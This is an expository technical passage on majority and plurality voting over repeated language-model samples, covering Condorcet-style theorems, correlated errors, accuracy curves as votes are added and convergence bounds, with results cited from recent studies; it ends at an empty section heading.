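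Under Estlund's rule, when the leader and the voters all do better than chance, deference is compatible with independence if voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Estlund acknowledges that meeting this condition does not guarantee independence. For example, in the model of Boland and colleagues with p = 0.7 and π = 0.2, voters meet the condition because they agree with the leader 66% of the time and are right 70% of the time, but their votes have a correlation of 0.04.

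In Estlund's second example, the votes are supposed to be independent overall, when the leader is right, and when the leader is wrong. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.5, so independence would require both to be right with probability 0.25. His figures give 0.2375. By the covariance formula, the votes can't be independent in all three senses, because a (0.625) and b (0.5) differ.

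Even without full independence, a majority vote's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if votes are independent given the leader's answer and voters are right more than half the time even when the leader is wrong. Deference that raises a and keeps b above 1/2 is therefore harmless in the limit, and it can make a small group more accurate.

### What counts as a leader for one model

A language model can have a persistent tendency to misread a particular question. Suppose 60% of samples misread it and answer wrongly, while the rest are right with probability 0.8. Then each sample is right with probability θ = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Because resampling never changes the tendency, we can describe this simply as a misleading question, without a leader, although it also fits the leader model with π = 0.6, p = 0.8 and q = 0.

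A plan that the model writes once and every sample follows is different because it can change between runs, as a shared opening can. Suppose the plan is sound with probability 0.7, and a sample is right with probability 0.82 after a sound plan and 0.42 after a flawed one. These are the figures for p = 0.7 and π = 0.4, so the limit accuracy with one shared plan is 0.7.

If each sample writes its own plan instead, the randomness in planning is no longer shared between votes. The votes are then independent, with θ = 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.7, and the limit accuracy is 1. The model, the question and the accuracy of a single sample are unchanged. Even a few separate plans help. If the samples are split equally among three plans and only one plan is sound, about 55% of a large vote still goes to the right answer. The majority fails only if all three plans are flawed, so the limit accuracy is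 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

Separate plans can also make the majority less accurate than a shared plan would. If only 40% of plans are sound, and samples are right with probability 0.7 after a sound plan and 0.2 after a flawed one, then θ is 0.4. As the number of samples grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 0 with separate plans, because θ is below 0.5, but to 0.4 with a shared plan, because the majority is then almost always right when that plan is sound.

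When someone asks a model the same question repeatedly in one conversation, the earlier answers act as an opinion leader for the later ones. The first reply comes from the same model as the rest, so it is natural to assume that the leader is as accurate as the other voters. If θ is 0.7 for a fresh reply and each later reply copies the first with probability 0.4, the majority of a long series of replies is no more reliable than the first reply alone. If the replies came from separate conversations, the majority would almost always be right. Real conversations are more complicated because each reply may respond to any of the earlier ones, not just the first.

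Hints and retrieved documents can work in the same way. A user may write "I think the answer is B" in the prompt, or a program may retrieve one web page and give it to every sample. If the prompt is fixed, the votes are still independent, and the hint or page affects only θ. A user can measure the influence of a hint by keeping the question the same and sampling the model many times with a hint that supports the right answer, then many times with one that supports the wrong answer. In the leader model, the difference between the two accuracies estimates π. Accuracies of 0.82 and 0.42 would imply π = 0.4 and a private accuracy of 0.42/0.6 = 0.7.

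A wrong hint reverses the majority more easily when the model's private accuracy is low. On a two-answer question, π must be above 0.47 for this to happen if private accuracy is 0.95, but only above 0.09 if it is 0.55. The model may also copy more readily when a question is hard, which would widen the difference between easy and hard questions. A single π measured over a whole benchmark could therefore hide the questions where a hint does the most damage.

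### Experiments with openings and irrelevant passages

Several recent experiments give a model the beginning of a solution and measure what happens next. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) used a correct reasoning step that contained everything needed to reach the right answer, and a slightly altered version that contained an error. It added the word "Alternatively" after each version and had models continue from there. Accuracy was substantially lower after the altered step, even though "Alternatively" usually introduces a different approach. Accuracy after the correct step was still below 100%, so the opening influenced the models' answers but did not fully determine them.

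*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls the effect of a poor opening the "Prefix Dominance Trap". It also tested good openings, taken from correct solutions and cut to 15% of the average reply length, which helped, though many replies still went wrong later. Letting parallel attempts learn from one another, the remedy it proposes, worked better than independent reasoning even after a good opening. This supports Estlund's claim that shared influence can improve individual accuracy. The benefit to a majority vote, however, also depends on how often attempts are right when their peers are wrong.

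The design closest to the leader model is in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026). The researchers compared five models on 131 competition maths questions that every model had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. For each model and question, they took one wrong reply, cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. The shared opening acts as a wrong leader for all 32 continuations, so the fraction that recover and reach the correct answer estimates b, the accuracy under a wrong leader. Comparing the nine lengths shows how accuracy falls as the opening goes further into the mistake. The paper's training method uses such openings to teach models to recover, which corresponds to lowering π in the leader model.

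Voting may still succeed after a bad opening lowers accuracy, since accuracy on a two-answer question may still be above 1/2. Maths questions have many possible answers, so the outcome there also depends on whether the failed continuations give the same wrong answer.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage in the prompt, and measured accuracy and the consistency of repeated answers. For the same model and task, the passage lowered accuracy but left the explanations coherent and the answers consistent. The type of reasoning a model used did not affect the loss of accuracy, but it did affect how reliably the model repeated its answer once the passage had misled it. A user who noticed only that the answers agreed would have no reason to suspect the passage, and sampling again with the same prompt would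 not remove its influence.

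## Votes among more than two answers

When a question has two possible answers, the right one can't win a large vote unless θ is at least 1/2. Most questions people ask a model have more than two possible answers. The answer to a GSM8K problem could be any number, and each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options. Self-consistency returns the most common answer, even if it lacks a majority. A model that usually answers a question wrong may therefore still be right by vote, if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

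### The theorem for a plurality

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this kind of vote. Take a question with m possible answers, exactly one of them right. The voters choose independently, and all of them have the same probability of choosing any given answer. If the right answer is more likely than each wrong answer taken singly, then

1. for any number of voters, the right answer is more likely to win the plurality than any other answer is, and
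2. the probability that it wins converges to 1 as the number of voters grows.

The right answer doesn't have to be more likely than all the wrong ones together. If the errors divide equally among the wrong answers, any θ above 1/m is enough. If each voter picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and three wrong ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a plurality vote among 301 voters is right 98% of the time, even though each voter is wrong 60% of the time.

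The proof of the first part pairs each tally that a particular wrong answer wins with the tally made by swapping that answer's count with the right answer's. The right answer wins the new tally, which is more probable because the larger count now belongs to the answer that voters are more likely to choose. The second part follows from the law of large numbers, since each answer's share of the votes converges to its probability.

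Being the most likely winner is a weaker property than it sounds. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the right answer wins outright only 26.8% of the time with 11 voters and 48.9% with 1,001. (List and Goodin count a tie as a failure, which is why 11 voters appear to do worse than one.)

Samples from one model on a fixed question meet the theorem's other conditions, so competence is again the only condition in doubt. With more than two answers, it requires the right answer to be the model's most probable one.

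A plurality vote also counts only each voter's first choice. List and Goodin compared it with rules that use every voter's full ranking, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. With 51 voters, each with a probability of 0.4 of putting the right answer first and 0.3 for each of two wrong answers, the plurality is right 66.6% of the time and the Borda count 76.0%. They built the rankings so that a voter who puts a wrong answer first is more likely to put the right answer second than third. A developer who asked a model for rankings might get a similar gain, but only if the model's second choices are that informative.

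### Convergence to the modal answer

The law of large numbers favours whichever answer is most probable, right or wrong. As Bay and Yearick state the result, the plurality converges to the modal answer as votes accumulate. Accuracy on a question therefore goes to 1 if the modal answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over questions, and leaving aside exact ties for first place, gives

**limit accuracy = P(the modal answer is right)**

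With two answers, this reduces to the earlier formula, because the right answer is modal exactly when θ is above 1/2. With more answers, θ above 1/2 still guarantees that the right answer is modal, but a lower θ may be enough. The share of questions with θ above 1/2 is therefore a lower bound on the limit accuracy.

The speed of convergence depends on the gap γ, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a bound for votes among randomly altered copies of a model and note that the same proof covers ordinary temperature sampling:

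**P(the plurality is not the modal answer) ≤ (m − 1) · exp(−nγ²/2)**

The proof takes the rivals one at a time.

1. Score each vote 1 if it is for the modal answer, −1 if it is for the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least γ.
2. The rival can draw level only if the total score of n votes is zero or less, which is at least nγ below what we expect. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, puts the probability of this at exp(−nγ²/2) or less.
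3. There are m − 1 rivals, so the probability that any of them draws level is at most m − 1 times as large.

Karge and colleagues' guarantee for voters with an opinion leader reduces to the same expression when nobody copies the leader. The table shows how many votes the bound requires for the plurality to miss the modal answer at most 1% of the time.

| Possible answers | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.02 |
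|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 23,026 |
| 3 | 265 | 26,492 |
| 4 | 286 | 28,519 |
| 1,000 | 576 | 57,560 |

A gap one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many votes. The number of possible answers matters much less, since going from 3 to 1,000 answers only about doubles the number of votes needed.

Fewer votes are enough in practice. In List and Goodin's figures, the modal answer wins 98.7% of the time with 101 votes when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, the gap between the top two answers is only 0.02, and a normal approximation gives about 11,000 votes for the 99% target, still far more than people normally draw. With 40 votes, the modal answer wins only about 56% of the time.

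Because the gap varies between questions, any fixed number of votes will be more than some questions need and too few for others. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, let the number vary. After each reply, their program estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's modal answer, the one it gives most often, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. The program stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the number of replies reaches a maximum. They prove that as the threshold and the maximum grow, the program returns the modal answer with probability 1, provided no other answer ties with it. Because the threshold concerns which answer is modal, and not whether that answer is correct, the program also stops early on questions where the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer.

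### Concentrated and scattered errors

With more than two answers, θ alone no longer determines the result of a large vote. Suppose θ = 0.4 on a question with three possible answers. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, that answer has a probability of 0.6, and accuracy goes to 0 as votes are added. If the errors split evenly, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, and accuracy goes to 1.

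The gap in accuracy between the two cases grows slowly as votes are added. With three votes, the winning answer is right with probability 0.352 if the errors are concentrated and 0.424 if they are split, with ties settled at random. With 51 votes, it is right about 7% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second, according to List and Goodin's figures, which count ties as failures.

An uneven split can be as bad as full concentration. If the two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, the limit is again 0. Let c be the share of all errors that fall on the most common wrong answer, whose probability is then c(1−θ). The right answer is modal if θ is larger than this, which means

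**θ > c / (1 + c)**

When c is 1, the threshold is Condorcet's 1/2. It falls to 1/3 when half of the errors agree on the same wrong answer, and to 0.09 when only a tenth do. If errors divide equally among m − 1 wrong answers, c is 1/(m−1) and the threshold is List and Goodin's 1/m.

Votes for the right answer can also be split if the software fails to recognise different forms of it. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time, writing it as "1/2" and "0.5" equally often, and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.3. A program that compares the text literally treats the two forms as separate answers, each with probability 0.25, so the wrong answer wins. The result therefore depends on which answers the program treats as the same, which matters little for multiple-choice letters but a great deal for algebra.

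Self-consistency relies on errors being scattered, so that c is small. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how often errors coincide in two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model. Users can switch whether Qwen3 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, without changing its weights. Each version answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

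| Benchmark (8-billion-parameter model) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes. Most of the individual differences are uncertain, and several confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence is that all ten differences point the same way. The model is also more accurate when it reasons, so its remaining errors come from a different and probably harder set of problems. To control for this, Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

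The probability that two wrong answers match is at least c² and at most c. If it is 0.77 on a question, as it was on average for GPQA Diamond with reasoning on, then c is between 0.77 and 0.88, and θ must exceed a threshold between 0.44 and 0.47 for the right answer to win. That is only slightly below the 0.5 needed with two options, even though these questions have four. At the AIME figure of 0.26, the threshold is between 0.21 and 0.34, so the right answer can win even if the model gives it only about a third of the time.

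### The plateau in released logs

In June 2026 Bay and Yearick re-analysed logs of repeated sampling released by other researchers. One log, from the AI company Hugging Face, contains the full replies of Meta's 1-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B to the 500 problems in MATH-500. In each of five separate runs, the model answered each problem 256 times at a temperature of 0.8.

A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Plurality voting reached 45% accuracy with about 64 samples and changed little from there to 256, although the right answer appeared at least once among the 256 samples for 88% of the problems. Only 20% of the problems had θ above 1/2, so if all the wrong answers to each problem had been identical, voting would have lowered accuracy from 27% towards 20%. Therefore, 25 of the 45 percentage points come from problems that the model usually gets wrong, but where its wrong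 answers vary enough for the right answer to be the most common.

Accuracy levels off at 0.45 because the modal answer is wrong on most of the problems where the right answer has no clear lead, not because the samples depend on one another. Bay and Yearick's run-to-run correlation, which comes from comparing the five runs in this log, is about 0.0007 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). Taken at face value, this correlation would raise the variance of the share of right votes in a 256-vote run by about 18%, because the effect builds up over many votes. But it is far too small to stop voting from working on problems where the right answer has a clear lead.

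The accuracy curve can be flat even when the winning answers to some problems are still uncertain. If the two most probable answers to a problem have probabilities of 0.21 and 0.19, the more probable one is ahead of the other after 256 votes only about 69% of the time. More votes would raise accuracy on some such problems and lower it on others, and these changes could cancel in the average.

Bay and Yearick suggest sampling up to a small multiple of the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This number was about 13 for the median problem in this log, so the answers were as concentrated as 13 equally common ones would be. The advice fits this benchmark's average curve, which flattened by about 64 votes, but it can fail badly on a single question. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is 2, but reliably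 identifying the more likely one takes thousands of votes.

In the GSM8K logs that Bay and Yearick used to estimate ρ, voting raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% to a plateau of 87%, and Llama-3-70B's from 93% to 97%. Llama-3-8B's most common answer is therefore wrong on about one problem in eight, even though its errors could fall on any number. Bay and Yearick could not report a plateau for the MATH problems because their program could not reliably extract answers written as mathematical expressions.

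### Plateaus in newer models

The Llama models date from 2024, and the one with the lowest plateau is very small. Komiyama and colleagues estimated the limit accuracy of 11 newer open models on four benchmarks of hard maths and science questions, using at least 80 replies per problem from each model. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the limit accuracy was 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. GPT-OSS-20B's modal answer was therefore wrong on about three problems. These figures are uncertain because 80 replies can't reliably separate two answers that are nearly tied.

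Komiyama and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy still rose between 10 and 100 votes on all four benchmarks. On the previous year's AIME problems, *Best-of-Majority* (2025) found no improvement from majority voting between 100 and 2,000 samples. So the plateau on hard competition maths seems to begin at around 100 votes, not much later than the 64 or so that the small Llama model needed on easier problems.

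Individual votes may settle sooner. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* compared 16-sample votes from three open reasoning models on recent contest problems with eight more responses from the same model. No answer other than the vote's winner appeared in seven or more of the eight responses. When the vote was wrong, the extra responses usually did not agree on any answer. Many of the remaining errors therefore seem to occur on questions where no answer has a large lead, and a few more samples are unlikely to settle those questions.

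The clearest change is that voting has less accuracy left to add. On MATH-500, where the small Llama model gained 18 points from voting, the four reasoning models that Althoubi tested were already right 95% to 96% of the time with one sample. Eight votes added 1.1 points. Four models without reasoning started at 84% to 90% and gained 3.5 points. That gain is about three times as large, but Althoubi points out that these models also had about three times as many errors to correct. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

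That fraction varies. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the other models. On GSM8K, it removed 40% to 60% of the errors for the two larger Llama models, though with thousands of votes instead of eight.

Voting with newer models also depends less on scattered errors. These help only on questions where θ is below 1/2, by letting the right answer win with less than half the votes. Such questions made up about 80% of MATH-500 for the small Llama model. For the two Qwen3 models, Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right. Averaged over the five benchmarks, they made up 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. If those counts are close to the true shares, scattered errors can add at most about 14 points to the limit accuracy of the reasoning versions, whose errors are also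 less scattered. The limit for such models is therefore close to the share of questions with θ above 1/2, as it would be in a vote between two answers. The newer models in these studies all have at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may differ.

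## How accuracy changes as votes are added

In a vote between two answers, each added pair of votes raises accuracy on a given question if θ is above 1/2 and lowers it if θ is below 1/2. Accuracy over a set of questions can still rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, because accuracy approaches its limit faster on some questions than on others.

### Why the average can turn

To see this, we can average the formula for two more votes over the questions. Going from 2k+1 votes to 2k+3 changes accuracy by

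**C(2k+1, k+1) · E[(θ(1−θ))^(k+1) · (2θ−1)]**

where E is the average over questions. The sign of 2θ−1 gives the direction of each question's contribution. The other factor, θ(1−θ), determines how long the contribution lasts, because its exponent grows with every pair of votes. It is 0.25 at θ = 0.5, 0.24 at θ = 0.4 and only 0.09 at θ = 0.9. Questions far from 1/2 therefore settle after a few votes, and those near 1/2 decide the later changes.

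Liu gives an example with θ = 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. A single vote is right with probability 0.750. The table shows how much each group raises or lowers accuracy over the whole set.

| Votes | From questions at 0.9 | From questions at 0.4 | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.0504 | −0.0144 | 0.786 |
| 3 to 5 | +0.0136 | −0.0104 | 0.789 |
| 5 to 7 | +0.0041 | −0.0083 | 0.785 |
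| 7 to 9 | +0.0013 | −0.0070 | 0.779 |

At the first step, the gain on the easier questions is 3.5 times the loss on the misleading ones. Each further step multiplies this ratio by 0.09/0.24, or 3/8, so it drops to 1.3 and then to 0.5, and accuracy therefore peaks at five votes. At that point the majority is right 99% of the time on the easier questions, so more votes can add almost nothing there. On the misleading questions it is right 32% of the time, and this falls toward zero as votes are added. From 23 votes on, the majority is less accurate than a single vote, and its accuracy tends to 0.70.

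### Five curves with the same start

Liu compares this curve with four others that also start at 0.750.

| θ across the questions | 1 vote | 3 | 5 | 7 | 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 3/4, 0 on 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 on 2/3, 0.25 on 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 on 7/12, 0.6 on 5/24, 0.2 on 5/24 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
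| 0.9 on 7/10, 0.4 on 3/10 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| 1 on 24/49, 0.51 on 25/49 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.786 | 1 |

The first curve never moves, because the model is either always right or always wrong on each question.

The third curve dips and then recovers. At first, the losses on questions where the model has a 0.2 chance of being right outweigh the gains on those where it has a 0.6 chance. The losses level off sooner because 0.2 is further from 1/2, and accuracy passes its starting value at 17 votes. A developer who tested only three, five and seven votes would conclude that voting lowers this model's accuracy.

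The third and fifth curves differ by less than 0.002 at 101 votes, but one has almost reached its limit of 0.792 and the other will eventually rise to 1.

### The signed voting signature

Liu classifies every possible curve for two-answer votes using a quantity called the signed voting signature. Equal numbers of questions at θ and 1−θ cancel each other's effect on the curve, and the signature records what remains. For each distance d from 1/2,

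1. take the share of questions with θ = 1/2 + d,
2. subtract the share with θ = 1/2 − d, and
3. multiply the difference by 2d.

In the rise-and-fall example, the signature is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 at distance 0.4 and −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06 at distance 0.1. The entries sum to 0.50, which is always 2s−1, where s is the accuracy of a single vote. To get each later change in accuracy, we weight the two entries by powers of 0.09 and 0.24 respectively, as in the averaged formula. The negative entry belongs to questions closer to 1/2, so its weight shrinks more slowly, and it eventually outweighs the positive entry and makes accuracy fall.

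Liu proves that the signature and the full accuracy curve determine each other, so two sets of questions have the same accuracy at every number of votes exactly when their signatures match. For example, the earlier set with θ = 0.9 on 40% of questions, 0.6 on 30%, 0.4 on 20% and 0.1 on 10% has the same curve as one with 0.9 on 30%, 0.6 on 10% and pure guessing on the remaining 60%. Even from the full curve, we could not tell which set we had or whether it contained any misleading questions.

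If no entry in the signature is negative, adding votes never lowers accuracy, and each added pair raises it by no more than the pair before. This condition is another form of Dietrich and Spiekermann's tendency to competence. It is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose θ = 0.6 on 90% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 10%. The entry at distance 0.3 is negative because there are no questions at 0.8 to offset those at 0.2. Accuracy still rises with each added pair, from 0.56 towards 0.90, because the gains on the questions at 0.6 are larger from the start than the losses on those at 0.2, and they shrink more slowly.

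When θ takes only a few values, the group nearest to 1/2 that doesn't cancel determines whether the curve eventually rises or falls. Liu also constructs a set whose curve changes direction infinitely often, using infinitely many groups that alternate between the two sides of 1/2 and get ever closer to it. But the rises and falls of any curve add up to at most 0.5, so the later ones must be tiny.

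### The first account of the effect

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, first reported that accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. They found this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the 151 high-school physics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They collected 400 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.1, then simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from the stored answers, averaging over 1,000 runs. When they had the model discard answers it classified as wrong before voting, accuracy fell and then rose.

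The same rise and fall appeared on 500 fact-checking questions from the AVeriTeC dataset, with votes of 2 to 1,000 answers. The model answered one question correctly 67% of the time. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. More votes raised accuracy on questions like the first and lowered it on questions like the second, as predicted. Results for the largest votes may differ from what fresh samples would give, because these votes converge to the most common of the 400 stored answers, which could differ from the model's most likely answer on a close question.

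These questions have more than two options, so accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added, even on a single question. If the right answer has probability 0.40 and two wrong ones have 0.45 and 0.15, a three-vote plurality with random tie-breaking is right with probability 0.406, slightly higher than the 0.40 for a single vote. With many votes, the wrong answer at 0.45 almost always wins, and accuracy approaches 0.

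For two answers and two groups of questions, Chen and colleagues also worked out when the curve turns. Let a be the share of questions with accuracy θ₁, above 1/2, and let the rest have accuracy θ₂, below 1/2. Accuracy rises and then falls if the misleading questions are closer to 1/2 and the first step is a net gain. With θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.4, this requires a to be above 0.4. (The printed theorem attaches its conditions on a to the wrong shapes, but the formula in its proof gives this result.) The best number of votes is then, up to rounding,

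**n = 2 · log[a(2θ₁−1) / ((1−a)(1−2θ₂))] / log[θ₂(1−θ₂) / (θ₁(1−θ₁))]**

For Liu's example, the formula gives 4.6, and accuracy actually peaks at 5 votes. The best number of votes is very sensitive to the mix of questions. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 60% easy questions and θ₂ = 0.4, it was 5 when θ₁ was 0.85 and 30 when θ₁ was 0.65.

### Tests on newer models

Evidence that accuracy falls with more votes is weaker for newer models. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models released in late 2025. With five votes instead of one, accuracy rose from 78% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and from 81% to 86% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 78% to 74.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

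The drop for Claude is about four problems. Even if four problems went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance alone would make all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight. The baselines are also suspiciously low, since the much older Llama-3-70B averaged 93% on GSM8K with a single sample. Mehta limited replies to 1,024 tokens and used a program to extract the final number, and either step could have caused some of the errors.

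*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, also by Liu, reports a larger test. Three small models from 2024 and early 2025 answered two sets of 8,192 yes-or-no questions five times at each of three temperatures. Across the 18 combinations of model, question set and temperature, going from one vote to five changed accuracy by −0.10 to +2.57 percentage points, and accuracy fell in five of them. In five combinations, accuracy rose from one vote to three, then fell by at most 0.05 points from three to five. That is at most about four questions out of 8,192, so these reversals could easily be noise.

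The same paper tested Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, on 496 GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode off. The share of problems on which more than half the votes were right rose steadily, from 91.9% with one vote to 92.7% with nine.

Overall accuracy can stay flat as votes are added even when accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* kept 151 of the 198 science questions for a final test. On these, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 31.8% with either one vote or 64, yet voting lowered accuracy on 60% of the questions. The gains and losses happened to cancel, whereas in Liu's flat example there are none.

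Reasoning reduces the number of questions that can pull accuracy down, by an amount that depends on the benchmark. In Althoubi's counts of the problems that Qwen3 usually got wrong, turning reasoning on cut their share by a factor of 6.5 for the larger model on AMC, a set of competition maths problems, but only by 1.4 for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond. If accuracy still falls with more votes in newer models, it therefore seems more likely to do so on hard science questions than on maths. GPT-3.5 remains the clearest example of such a fall in these experiments.

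### What labelled samples can forecast

A developer with an answer key can measure part of the curve directly. Suppose each question has five samples, and three of the five are right on one question. Of the ten ways to choose three of those five samples, seven include at least two right ones, so the estimated accuracy of a three-vote majority on that question is 0.7. Averaging these estimates over all the questions gives the accuracy at three votes without any new samples.

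Liu proves that J labelled samples per question determine majority-vote accuracy for up to J votes, apart from the error from having a limited number of questions. If each sample is correct with probability θ on a given question, the accuracy of an n-vote majority on that question is a polynomial in θ of degree n. Its average over the questions therefore depends on the averages of θ, θ², …, θⁿ, which can be estimated from J samples per question only up to the average of θᴶ.

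Accuracy curves that differ beyond J votes can fit the same data from J samples per question. For example, question sets A and B have the same average accuracy and correlation, so two samples per question would give the same results on both, but three-vote accuracy is 0.784 on one and 0.808 on the other. Testing more questions would not remove this ambiguity.

The limit is harder still to determine. Liu proves that, for any finite list of vote sizes, two sets of questions can have exactly the same accuracy at every size on the list but different limits. In a simpler example, a model with θ = 0.501 on every question and one with θ = 0.499 have accuracies of 0.508 and 0.492 at 101 votes, but limits of 1 and 0.

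These results rule out a forecast that works for every possible set of questions. Forecasts can still be accurate if we know something about the shape of the distribution. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy at one to five votes and predicted accuracy up to 100 votes with a typical error of at most about 0.01, but their test sets were simulated and had only two levels of difficulty.

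### Bounds from two labelled samples

Even two labelled samples per question limit what the curve can do. They give the average accuracy s and the correlation ρ. *Two Calls, Two Moments* derives the exact range of three-vote accuracy that is compatible with these figures. Writing v for s(1−s)(1−ρ), the range is

**from s + v(2s(1−ρ) − 1) to s + v(2s + 2ρ(1−s) − 1)**

Let θ be the probability that one sample answers a given question correctly, s the average of θ over questions, and ρ the correlation between the correctness of two samples on the same question. Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³. Two samples per question give the averages of θ and θ², which limit the possible values of the average of θ³. Three-vote accuracy must therefore lie in an interval of width 2s(1−s)ρ(1−ρ), which is never more than 1/8.

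In Liu's rise-and-fall example, s is 0.75 and ρ is 0.28, so three-vote accuracy must be between 0.761 and 0.836 (it is actually 0.786). The same values only restrict accuracy in the limit of many votes to between 0.54 and 1.

The lower bound also gives a simple test. When s is above 1/2, three votes are guaranteed to beat one if ρ is below 1 − 1/(2s). In terms of the recorded pairs, this means that

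**pairs with exactly one right answer must be more than twice as common as pairs with none**

This guarantee covers only three votes. The rise-and-fall example passes the test, since 27% of pairs are split and both votes are wrong in 11.5%, but its accuracy eventually drops below that of a single vote as more votes are added.

Liu tried the test on Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 2, with 6,144 draws from a collection of long question pairs. The model classified each drawn pair twice as duplicates or not. Both answers were wrong in 966 cases, and exactly one was right in 2,310, more than twice as many. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed gain from three votes was 0.70 percentage points. When the model answered a third time on 1,024 of the draws, the measured gain was 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.8.

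Voting can still improve the accuracy of a model that fails the test. Qwen3-14B failed it on GSM8K, with 23 split pairs and 32 in which both answers were wrong, but nine votes raised its accuracy by 0.85 points.

Two samples per question can also show that voting isn't worthwhile. Three-vote accuracy differs from single-vote accuracy by at most half the share of split pairs, and the accuracy approached as votes are added differs by at most the whole share. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B produced a split pair, with one right and one wrong answer, on only 51 of 8,192 questions. On those figures, three votes could change its accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and any larger number of votes by at most about 0.6.

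To get a single forecast instead of a range, Liu assumed that question difficulty follows a normal distribution and matched it to s and ρ. Over the 18 combinations, the forecasts for five votes were off by 0.22 points on average, while the average change from one vote to five was about 0.7 points. The forecasts are therefore accurate enough to tell large gains from negligible ones but not to detect a slight fall.

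### How fast accuracy approaches its limit

How fast accuracy converges depends on how many questions have θ near 1/2. If every θ is at least δ away from 1/2, Liu shows that accuracy at an odd number of votes n is within exp(−2nδ²) of its limit. In the rise-and-fall example, δ is 0.1, so the bound guarantees that 231 votes bring accuracy within 0.01 of its limit, though about 85 are enough.

Convergence is much slower if the values of θ extend all the way to 1/2. After n votes, the majority goes against the more likely answer about 2% of the time or less on questions where θ is more than about 1/√n from 1/2. Questions with θ closer to 1/2 are still uncertain. If θ is not unusually concentrated near 1/2, the share of these closer questions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the bound on the distance from the limit.

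For example, suppose θ is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1. A single vote is again right with probability 0.75, and accuracy approaches 1 as votes are added. It is 0.877 with 9 votes, 0.961 with 101 and 0.987 with 1,001. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many votes. Accuracy reaches 0.99 with about 1,600 votes and 0.999 with about 160,000.

Questions with θ near 1/2 don't slow the convergence of overall accuracy if gains on those above 1/2 offset losses on those below. For example, if θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the majority answer to many questions is still uncertain after hundreds of votes, but overall accuracy is exactly 0.5 however many votes are added.

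*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of votes needed on a single question can grow with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the top two answers. With only 1/gap² votes, the vote still fails on some questions with a probability that doesn't shrink as the gap shrinks. For two answers with a small gap, that probability is about 16%, so with a gap of 0.02 the vote would still fail about 16% of the time after 2,500 votes.

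### Choosing the number of votes

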